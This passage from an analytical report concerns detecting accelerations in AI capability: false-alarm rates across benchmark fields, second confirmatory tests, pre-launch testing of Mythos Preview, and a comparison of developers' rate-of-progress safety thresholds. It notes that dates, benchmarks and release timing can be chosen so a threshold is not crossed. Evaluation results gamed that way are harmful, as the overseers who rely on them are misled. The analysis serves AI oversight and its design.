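A jump in one field can vanish in a general index, which is a reason to monitor fields separately. But every extra field is another chance for a false alarm. If each of 20 fields has a 1% false alarm rate per check, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

With monthly checks, it is 91% over a year.

The analyst can make each test stricter or check every alarm with a second test. Suppose the second test has a 5% false alarm rate and an alarm counts only if the second test confirms it. The false alarm rate per field drops to 0.05%, and the chance of any false alarm among the 20 drops to 1%. To get the same result with the first test alone, the analyst would have to raise its threshold from 2.33 to 3.29 standard deviations.

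Adding a second test loses far fewer detections than making the original test stricter. If a real jump is three standard deviations in size, the original test catches it 75% of the time, the two tests together 68%, and the single strict test only 39%. The second test adds new evidence, and the analyst needs to run it only in fields that have raised an alarm, on average one field every five checks.

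These figures assume that the second test's errors are independent of the first's. If half of all first alarms come from something that distorts both tests, such as answers leaked from the same source, the chance of a false alarm among 20 fields is 10% instead of 1%. A good second test therefore has newly written tasks and preferably a different owner. It must also be run on the same version of the model. Running it on an early checkpoint could lead evaluators to dismiss a real jump in the finished model, much as happened with Mythos Preview in April.

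A second test helps the general index in the same way. Suppose we check each alarm from Ho and colleagues' rule with a second test that catches 80% of real accelerations and gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is none. Then 81% of the confirmed alarms are right, compared with 21% of alarms from the rule alone, but the two tests together catch 72 of the 100 real accelerations instead of 90.

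### Before the launch

All of these delays start when somebody measures the model, and outsiders usually can't measure it before its launch. According to Anthropic's system card, staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced it on 7 April. Epoch AI's June estimate of the cyber jump came more than 15 weeks after staff began using the model.

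Developers can test earlier by running the same automated tests on a series of snapshots during training, which lets them see a rise as it happens. Anthropic saw signs during training that Mythos Preview would be very capable, so for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use. Trials with people take longer than automated tests. For its biological trials, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot and relied on the automated tests to show that the final model was about as capable.

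Early results can be too low, so a test that shows no jump during training is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. An outside group that tested a snapshot on AI research didn't have time to run many experiments, so its findings were only a lower bound. Anthropic also found that a bug had limited some of its tests to 200,000 tokens of context, although the models could use a million.

Scores can also be too high. For each automated biological test, Anthropic reported the best score from any snapshot, which is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger. But the best of five equally good snapshots will beat their average by about 1.2 standard deviations, which could look like a jump when compared with a single run of an older model.

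Testing at internal deployment matters most for risks that don't require a public release. A model that speeds up AI research can start doing so the first day staff use it. Testing at launch is still necessary, because many outsiders can't check the finished version until then.

### Thresholds on the rate of progress

The three largest developers have all written the speed of progress into their safety policies. Anterola and colleagues compare the texts:

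- **Anthropic** (version 3.2, April 2026) set its threshold at double the rate of progress expected without significant help from AI, if automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling.
- **OpenAI** (April 2025) required a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.
- **Google DeepMind** (September 2025) referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number.

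The wording of the thresholds keeps changing. On 2 April, Anthropic clarified what it meant by doubling the rate of progress, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anterola and colleagues' paper is dated 20 July but quotes version 3.2, so a comparison of thresholds can already be out of date when it is published.

They propose a common minimum, under which a model crosses the threshold if it makes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They show that this minimum and Anthropic's rule, which is double the usual rate for a year, both require 12 months more progress than the trend would have given. The first yields 15 months of progress in three months, and the second yields 24 in twelve.

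As detection rules, though, the two differ greatly. If the rate of progress doubled and stayed there, it would meet Anthropic's standard for speed after a year, but the ratio would stay at 2, below the proposed minimum of 5. This would still be true after three years, when the frontier would be three years ahead of the old trend. A cumulative rule would avoid this problem. It could report a crossing whenever the frontier is 12 months ahead of the old trend, however long that took.

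Anterola and colleagues apply their rule to Mythos Preview using scores they read off the chart of Anthropic's internal index. Mythos Preview scored 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 about 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 16.4 points a year, so the ratio is 2.66, well below 5. Measuring from Opus 4.6 instead gives a ratio of 3.29, but that model and Mythos Preview were only two months apart.

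The cumulative measure depends on the starting model. Mythos Preview had gained about seven months on the baseline trend since Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.5 was below the line that ran from Claude 3 Opus through Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Counted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, the gain is only three and a half months, so about half of the apparent acceleration was catching up to that line.

The choice of dates can change the result too. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company. If every model spends the same time in internal use, this raises the alarm earlier without changing the ratio. Mixing the two kinds of date does change the ratio, which rises from 2.66 to 3.9 when Mythos Preview is given its internal date and Opus 4.5 its public one.

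A company could also stay under the threshold by delaying a release. A gain of 24 points in 100 days would be 5.4 times the baseline rate, but waiting ten more days would lower the ratio to 4.9. The paper suggests external audits to prevent this.

The choice of baseline may matter most. Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed period, because a baseline that keeps updating would rise along with a gradual acceleration and hide it. But the 2024 break that Ho and colleagues report falls inside the periods that companies have used. Progress is already almost twice as fast as it was before April 2024, probably because of reasoning models. Doubling the rate since then would mean about 1.4 units a year, four times the rate before the break. Without a stated baseline, "double the rate of progress" could refer to an acceleration that happened two years ago or to one that nobody has yet seen.

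This is also why Anthropic's threshold depends on the cause of the jump. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether, for example, spending on computing power jumped at the same time. They add that faster progress may call for more safety measures whatever its cause, because defences against every other risk have less time to catch up. That argument is sound, but it supports a separate threshold for speed rather than the claim that AI is automating its own development.

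### Acting on weak alarms

Acting on a weak alarm can make sense because waiting lets unexpected progress accumulate. If the rate of progress has doubled, each month spent on confirmation adds an extra month's worth. An alarm that is right only 21% of the time may still justify a response. If an investigation would prevent the harm from an unnoticed acceleration, it is worthwhile whenever that harm is more than about five times the burden of investigating. A few days of extra testing would easily meet this threshold if the possible harm is a model that can break into well-defended networks.

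The case against is that weak alarms are frequent and mostly false. If each period in the earlier example is three months long, the rule raises about seven alarms every four years, and only one or two are correct. Staff who repeatedly investigate alarms and find nothing will learn to dismiss them. Pausing training or delaying a release also costs far more than an investigation, and a company that stops for a false alarm loses ground to rivals that didn't. If strict consequences follow automatically, developers have a reason to choose dates and benchmarks that avoid triggering the alarm. Anthropic itself calls the search for acceleration in performance trends "highly noisy and backward-looking".

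The objection is much stronger against burdensome responses than against minor ones, so the response should grow with the evidence. A first alarm could require the developer to repeat the test on fresh tasks, confirm which version of the model each score belongs to, and delay wider internal access for a few days. Restrictions on release or further training could wait for a second, independent test.

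That second test needs a deadline, because a developer who wants to continue has little reason to hurry it. If there is no result within, say, a month, the developer should have to treat the alarm as confirmed. Delay would then hurt the developer, which would have to fund good tests before the first alarm.
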